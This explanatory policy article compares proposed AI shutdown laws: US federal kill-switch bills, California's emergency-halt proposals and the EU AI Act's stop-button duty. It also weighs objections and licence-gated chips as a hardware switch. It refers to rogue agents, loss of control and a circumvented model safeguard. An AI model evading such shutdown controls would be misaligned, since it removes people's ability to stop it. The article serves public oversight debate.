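Governments first asked for voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set risk thresholds for their models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The agreement set out no way to halt agents that were already running, though some news reports called it a kill switch.

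More recent measures differ in who could order a stop and in what it would reach:

| Measure | Who could order a stop | Reach over groups of agents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | All agents on one company's covered model | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that develops the model | Aimed at one model at a time | Blocked from fast-track passage in the Senate; introduced in the House |
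| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agents use | All agents on that network, whatever their model | Introduced in the House |
| California's proposals | State officials | Aimed at one model at a time | Draft legislation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person who oversees the system | One high-risk system, which may contain several agents | In law, but its duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

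The two federal shutdown bills differ mainly in who decides when to shut a model down. Senator John Kennedy's bill would require a shutdown switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. A company that misjudges an incident, or would lose too much by stopping, could therefore leave its agents running. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro.

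The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of these measures that starts from the population of agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for keeping an inventory of every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them, and revoking their access. The standards would help a company find agents that its employees or suppliers had started without telling anyone. According to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026), federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be guidance for everyone else. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and would presumably gain customers.

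An organisation could use such an inventory to revoke access for a whole group of agents at once, including those running on openly released models. But its authority would end at its own network, so it couldn't halt an outside agent that had attacked it.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a kill switch. The law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but not to build a switch. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, asked state agencies to recommend whether the law should require a switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying on an ongoing basis that it works.

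That check matters because a switch can stop working as a company changes its systems. The federal bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but its only mandatory audit comes after an emergency order.

The agencies' recommendations came out in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu Agency, says state officials could halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. They could act before any harm occurred, while the federal bill requires an incident first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show they can shut their models down and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

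AI companies may have some influence over the independent auditors who check them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports. One recommendation is for state officials to consider assigning auditors themselves, so that a company couldn't replace one that reported a faulty switch.

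On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December.

Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, duties depend mostly on what a system is for. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to let the person overseeing the system interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must halt in a safe state, a point the American proposals don't emphasise. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

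If a company uses ten agents to screen job applicants and the law treats them as one system, the overseer would need a stop that covers all ten. Article 14 doesn't give the overseer any control over an applicant's own agent, even if that agent is exchanging messages with the company's.

### Federal and state authority

A federal law could override California's. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

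Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill, as introduced, would also stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown orders, so California might keep its kill switch but lose the power to require an outside audit of it. Trahan has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum.

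Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though probably in a more favourable Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses in November, and Lieu will join the House leadership in January.

### The case for a guaranteed stop, and the objections

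The sponsors argue that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring this ability. The poll shows that the idea is popular, but not how many people would accept a shutdown of services they use.

In an opinion piece, Lieu compares the switch with the government's power to recall unsafe food, toys and cars. The comparison makes a reasonable case for giving some authority the power to act. A company can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a carmaker can recall cars, because it controls the machines that run the model. The comparison fits openly released models less well, because a recall does nothing about the copies that people have made.

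Paul objected that a broad mandate could reach ordinary uses of AI. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt most makers of such software, but the software could still fail if the model behind it went offline. Small companies may be affected most. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that they are more likely to depend on the same frontier models, while large companies can afford a wider range.

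Under Lieu's bill, the department would consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require measures short of a shutdown. These include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last option could keep prescription software working, unless the earlier version has the same fault.

Officials could also misuse the power, for example by trying to suspend a political opponent's account. The Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred and answers the company's first appeal. After an incident, the order may suspend an account that the Secretary has identified as a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The proportionality requirement, the courts and a mandatory report to Congress offer some protection, but the bill doesn't set a point at which an order must end.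 California's stricter proposal would require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift the order once the danger has passed.

However, officials can already cause a shutdown without these bills, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's two models in June 2026. Roll Call reports that Anthropic said the government acted after learning of a way around one model's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu's office describes this as an awkward use of an export law. His bill would give officials a more suitable procedure without removing the existing one.

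Critics also doubt that legislators can specify the right triggers in advance. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that a switch could do economic harm if officials use it too aggressively or without clear standards. A definition broad enough to cover new kinds of incident may leave more to the judgement of whoever holds the power. The bill's testing exclusion might leave out the July breach, and its loss-of-control definition takes in minor cases. The bill would be better if the department could update the definition of an incident each year and emergency orders required a minimum level of severity.

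The hardest objection to answer is that there may be no single system to switch off. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, and Charlotte Wilson of Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on phones and laptops, so someone would have to find all of it first. This is a strong argument against promising that a switch can stop any AI system, but a weaker one against requiring a switch for hosted models, because the company controls the machines and can halt a very large number of agents through them.

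### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed putting the switch in the hardware, using AI chips that work only with a valid licence, as Axios describes. A chip would stop if its licence expired or someone withdrew it, whatever model it was running and whoever owned it. The switch could therefore stop a group of agents that used several models, including openly released ones.

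As with agents' credentials, how quickly chips stop would depend on how long each licence lasts. With week-long licences, the average chip would keep running for three and a half days after the issuer began refusing renewals, longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. With five-minute licences, an outage at the issuer could halt computer systems at hospitals and banks along with the agents.

A chip also can't easily distinguish a dangerous agent's calculations from those for someone else's weather forecast. The issuer would need the data centre's records to choose the right chips, and stopping a shared chip would interrupt everyone using it.

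Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against people who try to get around them. The issuer would also have to protect its keys, because anyone who stole them could keep dangerous agents running or, if the system allowed early cancellation, shut down other people's chips.

The proposal also depends on cooperation between countries. The think tank suggests that countries with access to advanced chips would have to make sure that all those chips contain the mechanism. If one country didn't take part, agents could still run there. A government might also refuse to buy chips that a foreign issuer could switch off, unless it had a say in the decision.

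It is already hard to track who uses chips subject to export controls. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. Nvidia now plans to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That could help an issuer enforce licences, but it wouldn't identify who is renting a chip or provide a way to stop the chip. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep working, and smaller openly released models can run on them.
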